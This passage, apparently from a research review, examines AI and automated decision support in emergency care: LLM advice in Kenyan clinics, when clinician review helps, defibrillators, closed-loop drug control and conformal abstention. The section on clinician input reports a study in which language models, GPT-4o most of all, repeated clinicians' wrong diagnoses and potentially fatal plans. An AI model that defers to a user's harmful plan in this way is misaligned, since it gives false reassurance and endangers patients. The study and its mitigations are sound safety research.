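The clinicians' own notes were riskier than the model's advice. Reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 initial notes (37%), and rated the potential harm as severe or life-threatening in 137. After consulting the model, clinicians fully or partly removed the risk in 118 encounters. In 362 others, they kept a potentially harmful plan even though the model gave helpful advice. Clinicians followed helpful advice only about a quarter of the time, although they followed harmful advice more than half of the time.

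Clinicians may have mostly kept their first plan, which is a simpler explanation than severe automation bias and severe distrust in the same people. They made no changes in response to the model in 62% of encounters. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases rated as major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept the original plan would count as having adopted harmful advice if the model had endorsed a wrong treatment in it, and as having ignored helpful advice if the model had criticised a bad plan. The 58% adoption rate therefore probably overestimates how often the model made clinicians' decisions worse.

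The ratings are also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were judgement calls. Clinicians may have had good reasons to ignore some of the advice, since the model sometimes suggested tests or drugs that the clinics did not have.

Other mistakes were easy for local staff to recognise. The model read "FGC", the clinics' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

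Health workers elsewhere have been more willing to change their plans. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, had staff at two Nigerian outpatient clinics draft a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan if they wished. The staff changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. How often clinicians reject advice depends on the setting and on how they receive the advice, so a hospital cannot assume the Kenyan figure applies to its own emergency department.

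### A randomised trial in the same clinics

Penda Health later replaced the button with a version that checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red rating. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without this version and found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

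Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Expert reviewers rated treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The higher-rated plans may have had little effect on patients, or treatment failure may have been too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit.

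The researchers also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

The individual figures don't show which choices the experts objected to, but they set some lower limits. Only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified choices concerned advice that the experts had rated safe. Clinicians fully accepted or fully rejected the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified choices must have involved advice that they followed in part. In these clinics, clinicians made the mistake of not properly following good advice far more often than the mistake of following bad advice.

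Neither Kenyan study tested review in emergency care. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. Those clinicians had more time than emergency doctors often get, so lack of time probably doesn't explain most of their mistakes.

### When the clinician misleads the model

Review works best when the clinician and the software make their mistakes independently, but a language model that has read the clinician's opinion is no longer independent. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, first with the case alone and then with the case plus a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their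 own analysis.

When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain was copying. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop varied greatly between models. GPT-4o, which the Kenyan clinics used, fell by 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro did not fall.

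The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. Clinicians had sorted these steps by their worst likely result, and the table shows how often three of the models repeated them.

| Worst likely result | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 90% | 59% | 39% |
| Moderate harm | 88% | 49% | 34% |
| Severe harm | 90% | 38% | 31% |
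| Death | 78% | 26% | 11% |

Suppose a tired doctor decides that a patient's chest pain is a heart attack when it is a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The doctor types in the diagnosis and a plan for a blood thinner, which could make the bleeding fatal, and asks the model for a second opinion. If the model repeats the plan, it gives the doctor false reassurance, because the doctor's own mistake now appears to have independent support. This may have happened in Kenya, where GPT-4o read the clinician's notes before commenting and endorsed some treatments already in them.

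False clinical details can mislead a model, as clinicians' opinions can. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which models accepted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis and reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases. A reviewer could catch such an error if they knew the correct information, but not if they had entered the false detail themselves.

Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. The runs can take place at the same time, so the filter need not delay treatment much, but it could remove a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also restored accuracy in the three models they tried. An even simpler precaution is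 to get the model's recommendation before the clinician enters an opinion. This keeps the model's advice independent, although the model can't benefit from the expert's view.

### When review does more good than harm

Clinician review helps patients when the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. For 1,000 patients, that means

C × H > R × B + D

C is the number of harmful recommendations reviewers stop, and H is the average harm each would have done. R is the number of good recommendations they reject, and B is the average benefit each would have brought. D is the total harm from the time review takes.

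In the first Kenyan study, clinicians stopped 48 harmful recommendations in 1,469 encounters (about 33 per 1,000) and failed to stop another 46 per 1,000. They also failed to act on helpful advice in 362 encounters (246 per 1,000). If the delay did no harm, letting clinicians decide would help only if the average harmful recommendation they stopped would have done more than 7.5 times (362 / 48) as much harm as the average piece of ignored advice would have prevented.

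Reviewers rated 32% of the model's harmful recommendations as major concerns and 25% of the risks in clinicians' own notes as severe or life-threatening. The scales differ, but these ratings don't suggest a sevenfold difference. Taken at face value, the Kenyan figures imply that patients would have been safer if clinicians had always followed the model's advice.

Removing clinicians goes too far, because the model's advice depended on a clinician who had already examined the patient and written the notes. Without that clinician, the model would lack the information that made its advice good. Some of the ignored advice was probably impractical, and the reviewers judged it from records alone. The figures support requiring clinicians to give a reason when they dismiss advice more than they support removing clinicians.

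The harm from delay varies much more between emergencies than the other terms do. Every row of the table uses the Kenyan figure of 33 harmful recommendations stopped per 1,000 patients and the assumption that reviewers never reject good advice. The last column shows what share of those 33 errors would have to be fatal for review to save more lives than are lost to delay.

| Emergency | Time taken by review | Deaths caused by the delay, per 1,000 | Share of stopped errors that must be fatal |
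|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest with a treatable rhythm | 1 minute | 50 | More than 100% |
| Cardiac arrest with a treatable rhythm | 30 seconds | 25 | 76% |
| Suspected sepsis, no clinician free | 2 hours | 4.8 | 15% |
| Suspected sepsis, clinician present | 5 minutes | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Stable infection | 5 minutes | 0.03 | 0.1% |

For cardiac arrest, the table assumes that half of the patients would survive with an immediate shock and that each minute of delay removes a tenth of that chance. For the infections, it uses the estimate that each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, starting from a death rate of 6% in suspected sepsis and 1% in stable infection. That estimate comes from sepsis, so it probably overstates the danger of delay in stable infection.

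In cardiac arrest, a one-minute check would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if every error it stopped would have been fatal. In a stable infection, the check is worth making if just one in 1,000 of those errors would have been fatal. The Kenyan error rate would not apply to a defibrillator, but if a defibrillator made fewer errors, there would be even less reason to check each shock.

Wrongly rejecting good recommendations can cause more deaths than the delay from review. Suppose reviewers of stable infections wrongly reject 246 good recommendations per 1,000, as in Kenya. If each rejection postpones antibiotics by an hour, the rejections cause about 0.1 deaths, three times as many as the delay from a five-minute check. For review to prevent as many deaths as it causes, one in 250 of the errors it stops would have to be fatal. If nobody corrects the wrong rejections for a day, they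 cause about 2.4 deaths, and the required share rises to one in 14. A hospital that keeps review should therefore promptly reassess patients whose recommended treatment a clinician rejected.

### Should a weak check stay?

Supporters of keeping a weak check can point out that the Kenyan clinicians stopped 42% of the harmful advice, which reduced the share of encounters it affected from 7.8% to 4.6%. Few engineers would remove a safety barrier because it stops only two errors in five. The check is also most useful for patients unlike those in the software's tests. Sivanathan and colleagues cite AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system that interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had first excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. The study therefore cannot show that the system would be safe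 without that screening and supervision.

Their opponents argue that a person should not overrule a more accurate machine. In a study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians at every stage of diagnosis on real emergency cases. AI systems also outperformed clinicians in the NOHARM and remote-monitoring studies described earlier. If less accurate reviewers make the final decision, they will remove some of the software's advantage.

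Both sides can be right, depending on how accurate the software is. Let a be the share of recommendations that are correct, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer stops, and r the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. If every mistake does equal harm, review improves the result only when

r < c × (1 − a) / a

If a reviewer stops 42% of errors, as in Kenya, and the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer can reject up to 4.7% of correct recommendations before review blocks more correct recommendations than wrong ones. If the software is right 98% of the time, that limit falls to 0.9%. More accurate software therefore makes reviewing every recommendation harder to justify, even if the reviewer is just as good at spotting errors.

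Average accuracy should not settle the matter, however, because some mistakes are much worse than others. The OpenAI model that beat the attending physicians was not significantly better at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions that kill if doctors overlook them. It also worked from notes that clinicians had written. A reviewer who only rereads those notes is likely to add little, but examining the patient can reveal facts that the software never had. The nurses who did better with an AI tool in the triage evaluation that Xi summarised could see their patients, so their results support combining the software's output with direct observation.

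The equation also suggests a narrower review. Before software starts fluids for suspected sepsis, a nurse could spend one minute checking only for warning signs that may be missing from the record, such as a dialysis catheter, swollen legs or laboured breathing. On the figures above, that minute's delay would cause about 0.04 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The nurse would not reconsider the diagnosis, so would have few chances to reject good advice.

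## Devices that treat without clinician review

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that analyses the heart rhythm of a person who has collapsed and determines whether an electric shock could help. Airports, schools and government buildings keep AEDs for bystanders with minimal training. FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes semi-automated models, which tell the user to press a button to give the shock, from fully automated ones, which give it themselves. In both types, software makes the medical decision because most bystanders can't read a heart tracing.

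### Accuracy and errors of automated defibrillators

A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation and some cases of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. It does not help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it could harm one that is beating normally. The American Heart Association recommended minimum accuracy figures for AEDs in 1997, and national and international standards now use those figures, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) measured how AEDs performed in 285 cardiac arrests that Paris firefighters treated.

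| Rhythm | Correct action | Required accuracy | Accuracy in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% |

The first row gives sensitivity and the others give specificity. For fast ventricular tachycardia, the required sensitivity is only 75%. One Philips model reached 78% on test recordings, according to Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*.

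The 100% accuracy for normal rhythm rests on 16 analyses, so the true error rate could be as high as 17%. The lead author also works for the manufacturer. *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of cardiac arrests in children, reports another 114 analyses of normal rhythm without an error. But the AEDs in that study missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock, including 4 of the 6 cases of fast ventricular tachycardia.

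Chest compressions distort the ECG signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that compressions reduced one commercial algorithm's sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation from 100% to about 72%. The Paris AEDs analyse the rhythm during compressions and, if it seems to need a shock, prompt the rescuer to pause for a five-second analysis of the clean signal. The first analysis wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 rhythms as needing a shock, and the second corrected all but three of those errors. The unnecessary checks interrupted compressions for a median of 10 seconds.

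Some errors come from unusual heart rhythms. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose lower heart chambers briefly stopped beating while the upper ones quivered. The AED misclassified the quivering as ventricular fibrillation and gave a shock. Its minimum signal size for ventricular fibrillation was lower than in other AEDs, which probably made this error more likely.

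AEDs can also fail mechanically or electrically. The FDA received about 72,000 reports of AED problems between January 2005 and September 2014, and manufacturers started more than 100 recalls, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016). In 2015 the FDA began requiring its strictest type of approval for AEDs.

### Whether the shock button helps

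The button on a semi-automated AED lets a bystander withhold a shock. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 3,310 rhythm analyses from 1,114 AED recordings. The AEDs recommended 1,091 shocks, of which 44 were wrong, and missed 26 rhythms that needed a shock. Patients did not receive 59 of the recommended shocks.

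In total, 67 rhythms that needed a shock did not get one. The AED failed to advise a shock for 26 of these, and for the other 41 it correctly advised a shock that nobody delivered. The remaining 18 of the 59 undelivered shocks would have been mistakes. People therefore stopped 18 of 44 wrong shocks (41%) but also 41 of 1,047 correct ones (4%). Even if a needless shock did as much harm as a missed one, this human check did more harm than good. A needless shock usually does less harm, since only two of the wrong recommendations led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

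Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs could prevent most of these errors. This is true of the 59 undelivered shocks, since the user failed to give the shock in 33 of them, but not of all 129 errors, because full automation would not stop people from removing the AED or correct a wrong analysis. The shock button also gives the user a moment to make sure nobody is touching the patient.

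AEDs have an advantage over sepsis software because somebody has already noticed the patient collapse. About a third of the analyses in this study involved a rhythm that needed a shock. At that rate, about 90% of the shock recommendations from an AED that barely met the requirements (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would be correct. With the same accuracy, 43% of sepsis software's alerts would be correct at Michigan, where 4.1% of patients had sepsis.

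### Closed-loop resuscitation, step by step

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, such as a pump. A device that controls blood pressure works as follows:

1. A clinician or the designer sets a target, such as a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg.
2. The sensor measures the pressure.
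3. The software subtracts the measurement from the target to get the error.
4. The software converts the error into an infusion rate for a drug such as noradrenaline.
5. The pump delivers the drug at that rate, and the device measures again.

A common way to do the fourth step is proportional-integral control:

rate = Kp × e + Ki × S

Here e is the current error and S is the sum of all errors so far, including the current one. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers that determine how strongly the device reacts. The first term depends on the current error, so it falls to zero at the target. The patient still needs the drug then, and the second term keeps the device delivering it.

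Suppose a patient's pressure is 45 mmHg without treatment, and each millilitre per hour of a noradrenaline solution raises it by 1 mmHg before the next measurement. Kp is 0.1 and Ki is 0.5.

| Cycle | Measured pressure | Error | Sum of errors | Infusion rate (mL/h) | New pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 14.8 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 17.1 | 62.1 |

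If the patient's condition does not change, the pressure settles at 65 mmHg with the pump running at 20 mL/h.

### How a faulty sensor causes an overdose

Doctors measure blood pressure continuously through a thin tube in an artery, connected to a pressure sensor that should be level with the heart. If a crew moves the patient to a lower stretcher and leaves the sensor 20 cm too high, the reading will be about 15 mmHg too low. A clot or kink can also block the tube. The table repeats the three cycles, once with a sensor that reads 15 mmHg too low and once with a blocked tube that leaves the reading stuck at 45 mmHg.

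| Cycle | Rate, sensor too high (mL/h) | True pressure | Rate, reading stuck (mL/h) | True pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 70.9 | 22.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 77.0 |

With the misplaced sensor, the true pressure levels off at 80 mmHg while the screen shows the target of 65. With the stuck reading, the true pressure keeps rising because the sum of errors grows by 20 every cycle. After six cycles, the true pressure is 107 mmHg. In a bleeding patient, high pressure can dislodge clots and make the bleeding worse.

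A maximum rate of 25 mL/h would keep the true pressure at or below 70 in this example, but it would undertreat a sicker patient who needed 30 mL/h. The limit is also not enough alone, because the sum of errors keeps growing while the pump is at its maximum rate. If somebody repaired the stuck sensor after six cycles, the sum would be 120, and the pump would not slow down until the fourteenth cycle after the repair. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by stopping the sum from growing when the pump reaches its limit.

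Software can detect that a blood pressure reading has not changed although the noradrenaline dose has nearly doubled. Either a faulty reading or a patient who does not respond to the drug can produce this pattern, so somebody has to check which it is. According to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, often only an astute clinician notices from the unexpected shape of the pressure trace that the tube is pressed against the artery wall. Staff can test for such problems by briefly opening the line to a high-pressure flush and watching how the trace recovers (*Applied physiology at the bedside*).

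*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reports that an arm cuff leaves gaps between blood pressure readings, and that a finger cuff pauses to recalibrate and becomes unreliable when little blood reaches the finger. Blood flow to the fingers is often poor in shock, when a closed-loop vasopressor system is most needed.

### Evidence from volunteers and pigs

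In *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017), researchers drew blood from seven healthy volunteers on each of three visits and replaced it with fluid using a different method each time. A fixed formula gave 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Semi-autonomous treatment, in which software assisted the decisions, used an average of 5.6 mL/kg, and fully autonomous treatment used 4.2 mL/kg.

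All three methods (a fixed formula, software-assisted treatment and fully autonomous treatment) restored the target pressure within an hour. At 20 minutes, pressure averaged 57 mmHg with the formula and 69 mmHg with the fully autonomous system. Almost all the reduction in fluid use came from responding to measurements, since full autonomy saved only 1.4 mL/kg more than software-assisted treatment, less than the variation between volunteers. The study therefore supports closed-loop fluid treatment over a fixed formula, but provides little evidence on whether to remove the clinician.

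Tests of more severe bleeding have used pigs. Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, cut the livers of 15 anaesthetised pigs and treated 12 of them with the ReFit system. Its targets were a mean arterial pressure above 60 mmHg and a heart rate below 110. ReFit first gave blood and calcium, then worked in 15-minute cycles, spending five minutes each on treating, waiting and measuring. It gave 5 to 10 mL/kg of fluid at a time, and only if the pressure trace suggested that fluid would help. It started noradrenaline at 0.03 micrograms per kilogram per minute and adjusted the dose in steps of 0.01, up to 0.3.

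All 12 treated pigs survived the three-hour experiment, while two of the three untreated pigs died within an hour. Four of the treated pigs travelled by helicopter, two of them after a 30-minute ambulance ride. These four became stable after an average of 42 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for the eight that stayed in the laboratory.

While the crew was moving one pig out of the ambulance, the cable carrying its blood pressure signal came loose. ReFit had no alarm, so the team took 10 minutes to notice, and restarting the system took another 15. Meanwhile, the pump kept giving noradrenaline at the last rate. When the signal returned, the pig's blood pressure was above target, and ReFit reduced the dose.

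The other incident came from the treatment rules. One pig responded so well to its first unit of blood that it needed nothing more for 45 minutes. When it needed treatment again, the rules allowed only salt solution, although its liver was bleeding and the system had more blood. A clinician would probably have questioned that choice.

### Evidence from a test bench and from patients

Simulation results show how much a controller's performance depends on its settings. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten controllers at a US Army institute, a cautious and an aggressive version of each of five designs. In place of a patient, the tests used a loop of tubes and pumps that imitated how pigs' blood pressure responds to fluid and noradrenaline. Each controller had 30 minutes to reach and hold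 65 mmHg from starting pressures of 35, 45 and 55 mmHg, while the loop kept losing fluid.

Cautious versions had the three best overall scores. One aggressive controller performed well when starting from 35 mmHg, but when starting from 55 mmHg it overshot the target by 21%, reaching about 79 mmHg. One cautious controller starting from 35 mmHg failed to reach the target within half an hour. A controller tuned for one patient can therefore be dangerous for another, even with a perfect sensor.

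The researchers ran each test only once, and the bench reproduced blood pressure but not heart rate or the amount of blood the heart pumps. Noradrenaline can produce a normal pressure while the organs still receive too little blood, so a controller could score perfectly on the bench and still treat a patient inadequately. Lopez and colleagues also cite trials in which automated noradrenaline held blood pressure on target well compared with manual adjustment. The patients in those trials had severe brain injury or had undergone major abdominal surgery, and they were treated in well-staffed intensive care units.

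The strongest evidence from injured patients concerns oxygen. *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026) reports a randomised trial in 195 trauma and emergency surgery patients on ventilators. A device adjusted the oxygen in one group, and staff followed a protocol in the other. The target blood oxygen saturation was 92% to 96%.

| | Automated (97 patients) | Manual (98 patients) |
|---|---|---|
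| Median share of time within target range | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Patients whose saturation fell below 88% | 22% | 38% |

The automated system kept patients in range slightly less of the time, but the difference was within the trial's preset margin for "not worse". It used less oxygen, and fewer patients had dangerously low saturation (p = 0.04). Preventing low oxygen matters more to patients than time within a narrow range, so the result favours the device. However, clinicians were still caring for these patients, and the trial did not test what happens when a sensor slips off and nobody is nearby.

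### US military programmes

The US military wants automated treatment systems for casualties whose evacuation may take hours or days. *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)* (Johnson, 2026) describes a platform that combines fluids, drugs, blood transfusion and a balloon placed inside an artery to limit bleeding. Until 2018, a person approved each action. Since then, the software has acted within set limits while a person supervises and can override it.

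Johnson reports that in more than 200 large-animal studies, the automated system matched the results of surgeons at the bedside. In a 24-hour test on animals with bleeding in the brain, blood pressure strayed from its target one seventh as much. None of these results come from patients. Johnson also co-founded Certus Critical Care, a company that contributes to the project.

ReFit's successor, CRUISE, uses sensors that do not enter an artery. In *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026), it stabilised every pig in an average of 46.5 minutes. Severe low blood pressure can make the signal disappear, so a backup program, which started in every animal, gives fluid and noradrenaline until the signal returns.

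Treating a missing signal as an emergency makes sense for a pig known to be bleeding badly. But a loose sensor also produces a missing signal, and the backup could then overdose a patient whose blood pressure is fine. The developers would need to test the backup with deliberately disconnected sensors before relying on it. The project's plans include an observational study in patients and a later study of how people use the system.

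In September 2026 DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals for a portable "ICU-in-a-box" that would add oxygen to the blood outside the body and control fluids and blood pressure. The work is to end with tests in large animals. DARPA considers a remote expert essential for situations the system cannot handle, whereas PACC-MAN's designers assume that communications may be cut off. A battlefield device may therefore be unable to reach an expert in those situations. DARPA allows for this with an optional mode that advises the local medic, who may have only basic training.

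### When unreviewed treatment is easier to defend

Letting a device treat patients without clinician review is easier to defend when the device has one narrow task, a measurable target, quick feedback, limited doses and a safe fallback. The table shows how these conditions apply to automated oxygen, to noradrenaline for a patient with confirmed septic shock, and to sepsis treatment as a whole.

| Condition | Oxygen on a ventilator | Noradrenaline in septic shock | All sepsis treatment |
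|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Yes | Yes, after diagnosis | No |
| Measurable target | Yes | Partly | No |
| Quick feedback | Yes | Yes | Only for some treatments |
| Limited doses | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Safe fallback | Yes, if staff are near | Only if staff are near | Differs by treatment |

Treating sepsis is a broad task that involves confirming an infection, choosing antibiotics, giving fluids and sometimes draining an abscess. Even blood pressure control depends on the diagnosis. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* states that automatic control requires the low pressure to be caused mainly by relaxed blood vessels, with little contribution from lost fluid or a weak heart. Septic shock often meets this condition once the patient has had enough fluid, but bleeding and heart attacks do not.

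A wrong diagnosis is especially dangerous with these devices because they can hide it. The FDA warns that automatic treatment can keep a measurement stable while the patient deteriorates, so the usual alarm never sounds. If a bleeding patient were on a device that treats sepsis, the screen might show a blood pressure of 65 mmHg for an hour while the noradrenaline dose kept rising. The device should therefore sound an alarm when the dose rises as well as when blood pressure falls.

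A device that gives noradrenaline can correct a wrong dose at the next measurement, but it cannot correct a wrong antibiotic this way because no sensor can show within minutes whether the drug is working. A clear benefit may take a day or more to appear. Choosing an antibiotic is therefore a single decision based on a prediction, and repeating the measurement does not make it safer.

Dose limits protect patients less well when the treatment is hard to reverse. The effect of noradrenaline fades soon after a pump stops giving it, but the pump cannot remove a litre of fluid it has already given. A closed-loop system might have given the woman in Nevada, whose kidneys were failing, less fluid than the protocol called for, because the system would have stopped when her blood pressure recovered. But if her pressure had stayed low, a system that measured only blood pressure would have kept giving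 fluid up to its limit while her lungs filled.

In an example from the FDA's nonbinding guidance, a device whose sensor is disconnected alerts the user and continues the drug at a set fallback rate. It also displays recent vital signs, the amount of drug given and the reason for the change. The FDA also tells manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can respond. In a crowded emergency department, a nurse may take ten minutes to reach the bed, so designers should test whether a patient can safely stay at the fallback rate for that long.

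These conditions favour a division of labour in sepsis. A clinician would diagnose septic shock, choose the antibiotic and decide how much fluid the patient can tolerate. A device would then adjust noradrenaline within limits while staff stay within earshot. Part of this has a precedent in a 2008 controller, cited by Lopez and colleagues, that gradually reduced noradrenaline in septic shock patients, adjusting the rate every seven minutes. The patients already had a diagnosis and were on the drug.

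## Systems that withhold a recommendation and call a clinician

Some software recommends treatment only when its inputs and its confidence are within set limits. Otherwise it gives no recommendation and a clinician takes over. This divides the work by patient rather than by task, as happens when a clinician diagnoses septic shock and a device adjusts the noradrenaline.

Withholding some recommendations is meant to direct clinicians' limited time to the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians have time to check 150. If they choose at random, they will see seven or eight of the wrong ones on average. If they instead check 150 that the software withheld, and 30 of those are wrong, they will see about four times as many.

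Sivanathan and colleagues report that the confidence filter in the primary care system mentioned earlier held back 82% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the correct one. But most of the diagnoses it held back matched the clinician's, so most handovers would not have changed the diagnosis.

### Missing data, unfamiliar patients and close choices

Software may withhold a recommendation because an input is missing, such as a blood count. A nurse can often fix this without a doctor by getting the blood count.

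Even a patient with complete, recent data can be unlike anyone in the training records. For example, some people with heart failure have an implanted pump that leaves them with almost no pulse, so an ordinary cuff may not measure their blood pressure reliably. Repeating the measurement would not help much, so the patient needs a clinician who knows about the pump.

Finally, the software may rate two treatments, such as fluids and noradrenaline, almost equally even when the patient is typical. A handover wastes the clinician's time if both would work equally well, but it is worthwhile if one could do serious harm and the clinician can find out which, for example by noticing a dialysis catheter.

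The sepsis model in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* abstains when its confidence that the patient has sepsis is between 25% and 75%. This rule cannot catch confident mistakes, which are common with patients unlike those in a model's training data, so a system also needs a way to detect such patients.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

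Conformal prediction is a way to decide whether a new patient is too unusual for the software. It works with almost any model:

1. Set aside n calibration cases, which are past patients the model did not train on.
2. Give each of them a strangeness score, for example the distance between their data and those of the most similar training patients.
3. Calculate the same score for the new patient.
4. Convert its rank into a p-value.
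5. Abstain if the p-value is at or below a cutoff, such as 0.05.

The p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases. A new patient has a strangeness score of 7.2, and three calibration cases score 7.2 or higher. The p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.04, so the software withholds its recommendation and calls a clinician. If 11 calibration cases had scored 7.2 or higher, the p-value would be 0.12 and the software would make its recommendation.

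If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. The software will therefore abstain on at most 5% of such patients, whatever model it uses and however the scores are distributed.

That guarantee limits needless abstentions, but does not ensure that the software will notice unusual patients or that its other recommendations will be right. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) also points out that it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. About one in 20 calibration sets of 99 cases would, by chance, produce a needless abstention rate above 9%.

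### How a good average can hide missed cases

Another version of conformal prediction gives each possible answer its own p-value and keeps every answer above the cutoff. The software can clear the patient if only "no sepsis" remains, and it abstains if both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" remain. With a cutoff of 0.10, the remaining answers include the true one for at least 90% of patients (90% coverage).

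The missing 10% can consist mostly of the sickest patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive the lowest coverage that sick patients could have:

lowest coverage of sick patients = 1 − (allowed error / share of patients who are sick)

In the lung cancer data, about 23% of patients had the predicted outcome, so 90% coverage overall guarantees only 56% coverage of those patients. At Michigan's 4.1% sepsis rate, the same calculation gives a negative number, so 90% coverage overall guarantees no coverage of patients with sepsis. Software that cleared every patient would be right for 95.9% of them and miss every case of sepsis.

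Calibrating separately on sick patients fixes this, but with a 5% error limit, the software needs at least 19 calibration patients with sepsis before it can clear anyone. In the lung cancer study, separate calibration reduced the number of wrongly cleared patients only by sending nearly everyone back for review.

Coverage can also be worse than average for patients with missing measurements. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care with a 90% coverage target. The study grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, and the worse group's coverage was off target by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Calibrating the groups separately typically reduced the gap by about two points, but the benefit was smaller in analyses of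 individual hospitals.

Even a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one can lead to a harmful treatment. If the software narrows the diagnosis to septic shock or heart failure and gives fluids, a patient with heart failure may develop fluid in the lungs. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, added a penalty for harmful actions. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 period, the share of abnormal cases for which the software wrongly chose no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. However, the software also chose more unnecessary actions, and its average loss on the researchers' own scale tripled.

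### Why a crisis can void the guarantee

The ranking argument depends on new patients resembling the calibration cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that this resemblance is lost when either the patients' signs or the mix of diseases changes.

In an epidemic, if the new patients look unusual, the software may abstain on half of them instead of 5%, which is safe as long as somebody can see them. If they look familiar but have a different disease, as in the earlier COVID-19 example, the software will not abstain at all, because a strangeness score calculated from fever and fast breathing would be normal.

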